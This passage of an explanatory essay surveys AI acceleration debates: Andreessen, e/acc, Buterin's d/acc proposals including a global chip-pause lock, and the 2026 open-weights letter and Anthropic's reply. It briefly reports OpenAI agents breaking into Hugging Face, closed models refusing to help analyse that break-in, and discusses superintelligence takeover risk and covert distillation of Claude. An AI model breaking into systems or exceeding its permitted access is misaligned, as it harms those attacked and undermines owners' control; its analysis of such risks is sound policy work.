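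Tom Houlden extended the model to cover pauses in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, written for the effective altruism community. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses. With the corrected code, some pause is best under certain assumptions.

Jones acknowledged that he had left out spending on safety, and that it might be best to wait until safety work had lowered the risk. He also treated a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table allows. Some of his results are hard to believe. When he gave more weight to the future, the acceptable risk for a singularity that also halved mortality rose above 90%, because a vast number of future people would live longer. That result may be a better reason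 to distrust this way of adding up welfare than to accept the risk.

The model does not determine whose attitude to risk should count. Jones points out in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his Stanford institute, SIEPR, that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries might also accept more, since extra income is worth more to them. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, Jones has since estimated that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on averting catastrophe from AI. A government could do that without stopping AI, though such spending is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's list of enemies.

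### "Why AI Will Save the World"

In June 2023, four months before the manifesto, Andreessen published an essay on the Andreessen Horowitz website, "Why AI Will Save the World", in which he explained why he gave the risk of extinction so little weight. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

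In the essay he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a system does not have to be alive to pursue something its owners never intended, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident undermines the claim that people control AI because they built it, though it is not evidence that extinction is likely.

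Andreessen's better objection was that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis and no way of knowing when danger is near. They should have an answer to this. But a risk isn't zero just because it is hard to test for, and his claim that any slowdown will cause deaths is also hard to test.

He also questioned the motives of people who supported AI rules. Borrowing from the history of Prohibition, he divided them into sincere "Baptists" and "bootleggers" who would profit from the restrictions, and he warned that the bootleggers usually win. He called the AI risk movement a cult, but he accepted that attacking people's motives was not enough and that their arguments needed an answer.

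Andreessen conceded that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but thought it was too late to contain a technology made of "math and code" that anyone can learn from free courses. He wanted governments to enforce existing laws, which already forbid hacking and bioweapons, and to use AI to defend against both. These proposals are risk management by any ordinary definition, though he listed that term among his enemies in the manifesto four months later.

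The essay, unlike the manifesto, argues for open models. Andreessen wanted open-source AI to spread freely and compete with both large companies and start-ups. The manifesto never mentions open weights, and comes closest with a remark that anyone with "a cheap laptop" can contribute to technology. In the essay, Andreessen named Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk, yet did not explain how the United States would stay ahead while its developers published models that China could download. He could have argued that a country gains influence when everyone builds on its models, but he didn't.

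### Effective accelerationism

Two of the manifesto's patron saints are pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Their owners helped found effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want technology, including AI, to progress as fast as possible. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, welcomes accelerationism as an "overdue corrective" to gloom in Silicon Valley and dates the movement's launch to a May 2022 tweet by Beff Jezos. *Forbes* later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

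*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, an early statement of the movement's ideas, argues from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up. On this view, life does this, intelligence does it better, and capitalism organises intelligent beings to do it on a larger scale. It concludes that people should speed the process up, in line with what the movement's founders call the "will of the universe". The founders also argue, as Andreessen does, that an economy is too complex for regulators to steer and that competition adapts better.

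The argument from physics fails because the existence of a tendency in nature is not a reason to promote it. One reader illustrated this in a comment on the post with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body will return useful nutrients to the soil. The argument about complexity does not depend on the physics and deserves more attention, though it counts against bad regulation as much as against regulation in general.

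Andreessen insists that technology serves people and always will, whereas the e/acc founders have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of them expect intelligence to leave human bodies behind. Andreessen's argument about delay rests on the value of human lives, so he has to count the lives that a catastrophe would end. Someone content for machines to replace humanity may not regard extinction as a loss, and the break-even arithmetic is no argument against that view.

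Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both e/acc and its rival, effective altruism, as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's old impulses. That may explain why the ideas became popular with investors, but it doesn't rebut them, just as Andreessen's talk of bootleggers didn't rebut his opponents' arguments.

### Since the manifesto

Vitalik Buterin replied in November 2023 with an essay in which he shared much of the optimism but wanted protective technologies to come first. Andreessen turned towards Washington. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups, and their firm has lobbied on AI since. In January 2026 the firm re-released a podcast from June 2023, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), with a description that still presents fears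 of existential catastrophe as misplaced. The interview is old, so it is weak evidence of what Andreessen thinks now, but the re-release does not suggest that he has changed his mind.

Leaders of several of the companies he wanted to set free have since called for restraint. In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and within a day the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier.

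Some accelerationists now favour a slower pace too. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Nuclear power, Andreessen's favourite example, supports this view better than his own. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped to turn the public against nuclear power, and the industry lost decades. If a serious AI accident had the same effect, it would delay AI far longer than a year of testing would.

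## Buterin's case for speeding up defensive technology

Andreessen wanted nearly every kind of technology to develop faster. Six weeks later, Buterin (2023) replied in *My techno-optimism* that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead technology in the right direction. He proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that do harm or concentrate power. The essay appealed to people who agree on little else. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a Twitter account devoted to memes about AI killing everyone had ever recommended.

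### Agreement about the past, disagreement about AI

Buterin thinks that delaying technology by even a decade would be extremely harmful. His main evidence is life expectancy, which rose so much over the past century that the world wars are only temporary dips on the chart. He also thinks American regulators are far too slow to approve drugs.

But Buterin draws a different lesson from the history of pollution. New technology often fixed the problems that older technology had caused, because people set out to fix them. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that damaged it. Solar panels improved after decades of concern about the climate attracted engineers and public money. The free markets that Andreessen favors would not have produced these results on their own.

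The larger disagreement is about superintelligence. Andreessen had compared AI to a toaster, whereas Buterin considers it a new kind of mind that may overtake human ones. More resources and fewer threats would probably help such an AI achieve whatever goal it had, and humans use resources and could threaten it. A hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, whereas some people would survive even a nuclear war and could rebuild. Buterin calls this speculative, but thinks the arguments have withstood enough scrutiny to justify some worry.

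Buterin also dislikes many of the peaceful outcomes of superintelligent AI. When he asked people which fictional future with such AI they would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels. He objects that even there, machines make the important decisions and humans are little more than pets. He also fears that AI could help dictators. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and similar tools might let a tiny elite run a country without officials or soldiers who could refuse an order.

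In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) thought the prediction that machines will displace people needed more work. He pointed out that people still run competitive chess, even though chess programs play far better than any human. The example is less reassuring about agents that can act on the open internet than about programs confined to a game.

### Attack, defence and free societies

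The offence–defence balance is how easy a technology makes attack compared with defence. The idea comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that states are safest when defence has the advantage and they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because each can then protect itself without frightening the others. Buterin uses "attack" more broadly, for any action against other people's interests that they feel they must respond to.

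Buterin also argues that free societies survive more easily where defence is easier than attack. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may never give up power. Mountains helped Switzerland stay independent while its cantons and referendums made most decisions, and they sheltered stateless peoples in the highlands of Southeast Asia. Buterin contrasts both with the open steppes of Eurasia. These cases suggest that easy defence can preserve a free society, but not that it creates one, since mountains have also protected Afghan warlords.

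Buterin's modern examples are more persuasive, because in each one a defence reduces the need for coercion. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in search of hackers if software is secure, and less reason to punish people for spreading a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

The policy that follows from this is to influence the order in which technologies arrive. It is older than d/acc. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a version in 2002, and effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and time, call it differential technology development. Suppose that cheap machines for making viruses and cheap machines for making vaccines will both exist eventually. The world is safer if the vaccine machines come ten years earlier, and a government can help bring that about by funding them, without banning anything. Buterin describes d/acc as a "re-branding"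 of this idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

Someone has to decide which technologies are defensive, and Nielsen expected this to be very difficult. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive. A vaccine saves lives, but a government can kill people by withholding it. Buterin accepts that some cases will be doubtful, as they are with "freedom", but thinks the principle still holds. His view is reasonable for air filters, but general-purpose AI is itself a doubtful case. The same model can find a software flaw for a programmer who wants to fix it and for a thief who wants to exploit it, so much depends on who gets the model first and how quickly they act.

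### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. For physical defence, he thinks resilient infrastructure deserves more attention than missile shields. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war with Russia. He expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts and initial radiation, so he also wants communities to be able to live without distant suppliers.

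Buterin favours biological defences such as far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can inactivate airborne viruses while people are in the room. Balvi, an organisation that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall, has funded research on far-UVC and insists that its projects be open source. He wants people around the world to have a vaccine or other protection within a month of a pandemic's start, without compulsory measures.

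Cyber defence deals with attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as a theft from an online wallet. Buterin places much of his hope in zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. For example, a person could use the digital signature in their passport to prove to a website that they are a unique citizen of some country, without revealing which citizen. The website could then keep out swarms of fake accounts without storing a list of identities that someone could steal.

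Information defence is for situations where people disagree about who is attacking whom, as they do about misinformation. Buterin's example is Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that attaches a correction to a post if users across the political spectrum approve it. Under a simple majority vote, the larger side could label anything it disliked as false.

Buterin admitted that none of this dealt with superintelligence itself, and he doubted two popular answers, one of which was to let a single international body develop AI for everyone. He ran nine online polls that asked whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead, or everyone wait ten years. Respondents chose delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven. Nielsen objected that their distrust of central control was no surprise, because Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives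 to state-run currency. The polls are weak evidence of public opinion, but they led Buterin to wonder whether, instead of a system of licences, people might prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI research and compulsory open source for every model below that level.

The other answer was many competing AIs that keep each other in check, which is also a common hope among supporters of open models. Buterin had tried something similar with Ethereum, whose developers did not want the network to depend on any one program. The leading program's share fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only through deliberate effort. He expected AI to be harder to balance because the strongest system might improve itself and get far ahead of the rest. He preferred tools that keep a person involved at every step, leading through brain–computer interfaces to an eventual merger of human and machine, though this path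 would not help if superintelligence is only a few years away.

### Dropping one element at a time

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, an essay published a year later, defended the combination by asking what goes wrong without each part.

- If technology is decentralised but not defensive, no single tribe can easily become dictator, but attack may remain easier than defence. There is then a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent power as the protector. Buterin puts a decentralised version of effective accelerationism here.
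- If technology is defensive but centralised, the centre may be the source of the danger. Buterin's example is Covid. Research that governments funded may have started the pandemic, though nobody has proved this, and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.
- If defence is decentralised but nobody accelerates, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin concedes that restraint has worked so far for nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think it can work for ever.

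This is a good explanation of why Buterin rejects each alternative, but it doesn't show that a society can have all three elements at once. His own emergency measures for AI would partly give up two of them.

### Short timelines and liability

People who work on AI safety raised the objection Buterin found most compelling. They said better vaccines and secure software might be enough if strong AI were fifty years away. But if AI matches humans in three years and becomes superintelligent three years after that, there may not be time to build the defences, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered only vague appeals on this point. In January 2025 he proposed two measures, the milder of which was legal liability for harm done with AI.

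| Who would be liable | Buterin's reason | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They decide exactly how to use the AI | Many have little money, and some are anonymous |
| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | They have money and can make the service safer | There may be no deployer when people run an open model themselves |
| Developers | They also have money, and they shape the model | They cannot control what others do with published weights |
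| Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe | They would have a strong reason to secure it | The victims of a break-in might have to pay for the harm |

Buterin liked user liability best. He thought it would favour tools that follow a person's intentions over agents that act by themselves, and put less pressure on developers to close their models or monitor their customers. He thought critics exaggerated the problem of users who can't afford damages, since the average customer of an AI company can pay them and will want a product that is unlikely to get them sued. But he accepted that some richer party also had to be liable. He expected the most powerful models to be closed anyway.

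Surman of Mozilla had already asked the US Senate to spread responsibility across the whole chain from training data to product. Buterin proposed extending it to the owners of hijacked equipment. Such a rule would encourage every data centre and biology laboratory to improve its defences, whoever built the AI. It could also be harsh, since Hugging Face might have had to pay for part of the damage if the OpenAI agents that broke into it in July 2026 had used its servers to cause a catastrophe.

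### A pause button for computing power

If liability was not enough, Buterin wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He argued that a year of work in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it run only if it received a digital signature each week from each of three international bodies, at least one with no military affiliation. The signatures would be the same for every chip in the world, so the bodies could not switch off only one country's machines. If any body refused to sign, all the chips would stop. Consumer hardware would be exempt, which is partly why Buterin did not aim for a 100% reduction in computing power.

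Buterin designed the scheme this way because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety laws. A chip that works the same way for every owner leaves little room for exemptions. He contrasted the scheme with proposals for the United States to race ahead and then force limits on China.

A practical problem is that the lock works only on chips that contain it. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, all new chips have the lock, and older ones keep running. After *n* years the unlocked share of the stock is (1/2)^*n*. The lock therefore covers 90% of chips after

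log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 years,

and 99% after about 6.6 years. If governments had required it from January 2025, they could have cut computing power by 90% in the spring of 2028, but by 99% only in the second half of 2031. On the timetable in the objection, superintelligence would have arrived by then. Faster growth or early retirement of old chips would shorten the wait. Even so, governments would have to act years before the emergency, when the case for acting looks weakest.

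The scheme also conflicts with d/acc. Three institutions would hold a veto over most of the world's AI, and any of them could threaten to use it for political ends. Buterin might answer that they could only stop all the machines at once, which is a much smaller power than a monopoly on superintelligence. He called both liability and the pause button "temporary stopgaps", because within five years a laptop can probably do what needs a supercomputer today. He wanted people to use those years to build cyber, biological and information defences against the main ways an AI might take over.

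By 2025, d/acc was no longer a case against risk-focused regulation. A global lock on AI chips would be more drastic than the licences that Altman and the senators had proposed, and would allow a deeper slowdown than the 2023 pause letter had demanded. Buterin objected mainly to rules that exempt a favoured few and to rules that new technology soon makes obsolete. He made the second complaint about California's SB 1047 bill, though he did not think it threatened open source. He would support the pause only if convinced that liability was too weak. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* eighteen months later took a similar position.

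The lock has one clear attraction for supporters of open models, because control over chips would work on downloaded models as well as closed ones, as long as the dangerous models needed industrial hardware to run.

### Failures that allow no second attempt

Defences usually improve after they fail. Programmers fix a flaw after a break-in, and doctors prepare better after an epidemic. Nielsen describes the same pattern in governments, which responded more strongly to acid rain and ozone damage as the threats grew. He approves of d/acc as a way to strengthen this feedback. But no one could learn from a failure that killed everyone, and no one would be left to sue under liability law. Even a smaller disaster could cost more than any company owns. The computing pause could begin before a disaster, but only if three institutions recognised the danger in time.

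Nielsen's deepest worry was about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivially easy to make if anyone knew how. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist. If none do, he finds d/acc very sensible. If some do, he thinks the only workable protection is for nobody to discover them, and d/acc includes no plan for avoiding discoveries. The problem is harder with open models, because the owner of a closed model that worked out such a recipe could at least try to keep it secret. Secrecy would be poor protection over decades, since weights leak and other laboratories catch up, but it might delay the recipe's spread.

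Nielsen also asked who would pay for defensive technology. Safety is largely a public good, meaning people benefit whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. His example was the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin's first d/acc essay called for human choices to correct the market but did not specify how to change it.

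Buterin's 2025 essay gives a partial answer to how defensive technology could be funded. Liability would give companies a reason to buy defences, and for projects with no natural customers he proposed new ways to distribute donations. In one, "deep funding", human jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to some result, and competing AI models extend their judgements to thousands of other projects. Buterin admitted that critics of an earlier scheme he had helped design saw it turning into a popularity contest. Paying for a worldwide supply of vaccines is also a much bigger task than paying for open-source software.

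### Buterin's statements of 2026

Buterin still prefers AI that stays close to its users. In February 2026 he criticised a developer who had built an autonomous AI agent, writing that "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs was bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*.

In July, Buterin said he was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it. The Russian state broadcaster RT's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance de* (2026) reports that he also wanted people who disagree about the danger to agree in advance on signs that it was real, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. He still worried that a slowdown could leave a few governments or companies in control, and said humanity had no fully satisfactory plan for superintelligence.

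The warning signs would fill a gap in Buterin's earlier proposals. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, distinguishes the abilities to develop AI safely, to judge how risky it is, and to hold it back when necessary (*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, 2026). The chip lock was meant to provide the third, but Buterin had not specified when to use it. Signs as broad as "a severe economic crisis" would need exact thresholds before three international bodies could act on them, and they might appear too late in a fast takeover.

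Buterin's most recent essay, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), attacks the idea that the safest course is for responsible companies to win the race. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued against a campaign for AI workers to resign and publicise their fears. Alexander wanted to keep open a "plan C", in which companies that care about safety would build the longest lead they could, pause just before AI became truly dangerous, and use the lead to make it safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up.

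Buterin wrote that this plan is equivalent to an openly nationalist race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". He thinks people should use only methods that would make the world better if everyone used them, and racing fails that test because every group believes it can be trusted. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises his argument that if several laboratories followed the plan, each might come to treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat.

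Alexander's position is less one-sided than this suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also criticizes the post but points out that Alexander still supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Buterin's objection still holds, because a company that wants a long lead later has to race now, and the race makes it harder for anyone to agree to a pause.

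Buterin also sympathised with Chinese and other laboratories that publish their weights, because open models reduce the world's dependence on a few firms. But he suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would do nearly the opposite, physically splitting a powerful model's weights between countries so that no organisation held a complete copy. He probably offered this idea to people who fear open weights more than he does, since he set out in the essay to explain how he would approach safety if he shared their view.

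## The 2026 letter on open weights and Anthropic's reply

Buterin defended Chinese laboratories that publish their weights, and these laboratories were at the centre of the largest dispute over open models in 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). K3 also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of text answers and cost roughly 40% less. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledged K3 did not match the best closed models overall.

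Americans were arguing about restrictions before anyone could download K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish on 27 July. Few people could have run it on their own machines anyway, because its 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each.

### Talk of a ban

David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, blamed American regulation for letting China catch up. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote the day after the release. Other officials reportedly wanted to limit use of Chinese open models. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to them in 2025. A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are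 fighting back*.

One reported motive was to prevent a crippling cyberattack. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models. The security case for restricting K3 was therefore weak, though a later model might be more dangerous.

On 22 July nearly 200 start-ups, writing through a new group called the Little Tech Association, asked President Trump not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. They wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes their claim that American leadership requires strong American open models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide". One member, Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would make hundreds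 of companies "instantly die". This is a guess by someone with a stake in the outcome. Start-ups could have switched to American or European open models, though probably weaker ones.

### The accusation of distillation

The same day, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Distillation means training a model to imitate a strong model's answers to many questions, which takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

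Kratsios accepted that kind of distillation. Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem". He objected to large-scale, covert distillation of American companies' models, and said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said the company had used advanced Nvidia chips, probably obtained in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies that did such things.

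Critics replied that Kratsios had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, pointed out that Fable "went public on July 1", about two weeks before K3, and joked that the company must have set a world record for training. Moonshot could not have built all of K3 in two weeks. But *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Fable 5 had already been on the market before the Trump administration forced it off in June. A laboratory can also distil another model late in training, after doing most of the work itself. The dates make it unlikely that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but they don't rule out some copying.

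In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Better evidence appeared in September, after the open letter, when Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone, and over 151 million to Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, presenting the answers as Kimi's, and keeping at least some of them for training.

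Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so it has a motive to exaggerate, but three US security agencies made a similar accusation that month. They named Moonshot among six Chinese companies and wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic said the campaigns it traced had targeted its Opus models, so its evidence supports the general charge against Moonshot better than Kratsios's specific claim about Fable. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from them.

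China's Commerce Ministry denied all the allegations, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, but named none of them. It also cited the start-ups' plea to Trump as evidence that American industry opposed sanctions.

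### What the signers wrote

The open letter came out on 24 July. Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition behind it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the signers did not mention China or Moonshot. They therefore did not answer the start-ups' direct question of whether Americans should keep access to Chinese models.

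Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the programmers who promoted open-source software in the 1980s, when many people believed software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet. Its signers think the United States faces a similar choice about AI, and they give four arguments for open weights.

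The first was access, because a hospital or a small business can build on a published model without training its own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". The signers imagined organisations using cheap, specialised models for most work and saving the most capable ones for the hardest problems. This is a persuasive case for publishing good, moderately capable models, but a much weaker one for publishing the most capable models, which by the signers' own account most tasks do not need.

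Their second argument was that open weights increase competition among model developers and among companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. The third was that customers gain control, because they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their needs, and avoid depending on one supplier. Anthropic's customers had just seen the value of such control when they lost access to Fable 5 for several weeks.

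The fourth argument was about safety. The signers conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model once it has released the weights, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still concluded that prohibition was the wrong response. Attackers already use advanced AI, they argued, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security".

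Even if all of this is true, it does not address the risk the signers conceded. Defenders might get comparable models from a closed developer that vets its customers, although closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July break-in. The signers also did not say what a developer should do if it discovers that a model it has published is dangerous.

They made four requests of policymakers:

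- more access to computing power for start-ups and researchers
- investment in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation
- no "premature restrictions" on open models that would reduce competition or push innovation abroad
- targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying of closed models, in place of sweeping limits on distillation

The word "premature" implies that some restrictions might be justified later, but the signers did not say when. The clearest hint is their call for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". If the harm has to happen first, this standard has the same weakness as the 2024 letter's demand for clear evidence. But if a test before release could demonstrate the harm, the signers are much closer to Anthropic than the public argument suggested. They asked for better evaluation tools but did not say that any developer should have to use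 them.

Willison called the defence of distillation the only surprising part of the letter. It makes more sense as a response to Kratsios, although he too had called some distillation legitimate. The signers' exception for "unlawful" copying may be narrow, because if a model's output has no copyright and a company only breaks a supplier's terms of service, a court might treat the dispute as a breach of contract rather than theft.

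### From 25 signers to more than 270

The twenty-five organisations that signed at the launch included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz, but not OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic. OpenAI joined almost at once, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report datelined 24 July, lists it among 32 signers. Google signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). On the Monday, Nvidia launched a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to promote open models for defence.

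Willison counted 235 signers on 2 August. A day later, Microsoft's page for the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), showed more than 270. Amazon had signed by then, but Anthropic still had not.

OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, and their signatures may not mean they have changed their position. The signers did not promise to publish any weights, and Huang wrote that the world needs both closed and open frontier models. A company could sign, keep its best model private, and still benefit if the government stayed out of decisions about releases.

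### What had changed since 2023

The signatories of the 2026 letter had more commercial weight than those of Mozilla's 2023 statement but represented a narrower range of interests. Individuals signed the 2023 statement, whereas companies and other organisations signed the 2026 letter. None of the first 82 signatories in 2023 named Microsoft, Google or OpenAI as an employer, but all three companies signed in 2026. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, which criticise large technology companies, are not on the 2026 list, although their leaders signed in 2023.

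The 2023 signers had called openness "a global priority". Three years later the main theme was American leadership, which is an odd cause for some of the signers. Mistral is French, SAP and Siemens are German, Sakana AI is Japanese, and Lenovo is Chinese. A week earlier, President Xi Jinping had also claimed openness for China, telling a Shanghai conference that AI needed "a symphony of global cooperation" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Like Andreessen in 2023, the 2026 signers did not explain how the United States would stay ahead while publishing models that China could download.

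The 2026 signers, who again included Mozilla, were franker about risk than Mozilla's 2023 coalition. By calling the risks of open weights "distinct", they accepted that publication creates a problem that closed models do not have. They offered less on regulation than the 2023 signers, who had wanted to help regulators monitor large AI systems, and they asked for no duties on developers.

### Amodei's reply

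Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website late on 27 July. Sacks and others had accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost only the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses and researchers.

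He explained his position with two "nightmare scenarios". In the one that worries him most, an authoritarian government builds AI more powerful than America's and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He argued that open weights are irrelevant to this danger, since the worst model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

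In the second, people use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or the models have serious alignment problems and pursue aims their developers did not intend. Amodei thought open weights might be riskier than closed ones in this case, because nobody can easily monitor or recall them. But he thought banning American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is a strong argument against the ban that officials were reportedly considering, but not against a rule that stops developers from publishing dangerous weights.

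Amodei proposed three measures, including that the United States stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. More computing power produces more capable models, and China makes few advanced chips, so he concluded that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips.

He also argued that the government should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he said lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thought distillation could bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

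Both measures depend on Amodei's explanation of how China caught up. If K3 was good mainly because of smuggled chips and copied answers, the measures should widen the gap again. Some researchers Shen describes instead credited Moonshot's technical innovations. To the extent those researchers are right, both measures will achieve less than Amodei expects.

His third measure was mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thought tests should determine whether open models were too dangerous, rather than deciding this in advance. He mentioned research on training models in separate modules as one way to make open weights safer. He wrote that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective,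 and that China might agree because it also has reason to fear AI-made biological weapons.

He was too optimistic in thinking this idea was "close to a consensus". President Trump's executive order of June 2026 had called for a voluntary evaluation process and said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to EconoTimes.

### Where the two sides still disagree

Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights expand access and give customers control, and that they strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also endorsed the signers' proposal to deal with distillation through targeted legal and commercial measures. Neither side wanted to ban open weights as a category, so the argument about a ban was mostly with officials in Washington.

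He disagreed with two claims: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely" in both cases. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when a government treats it as an emergency.

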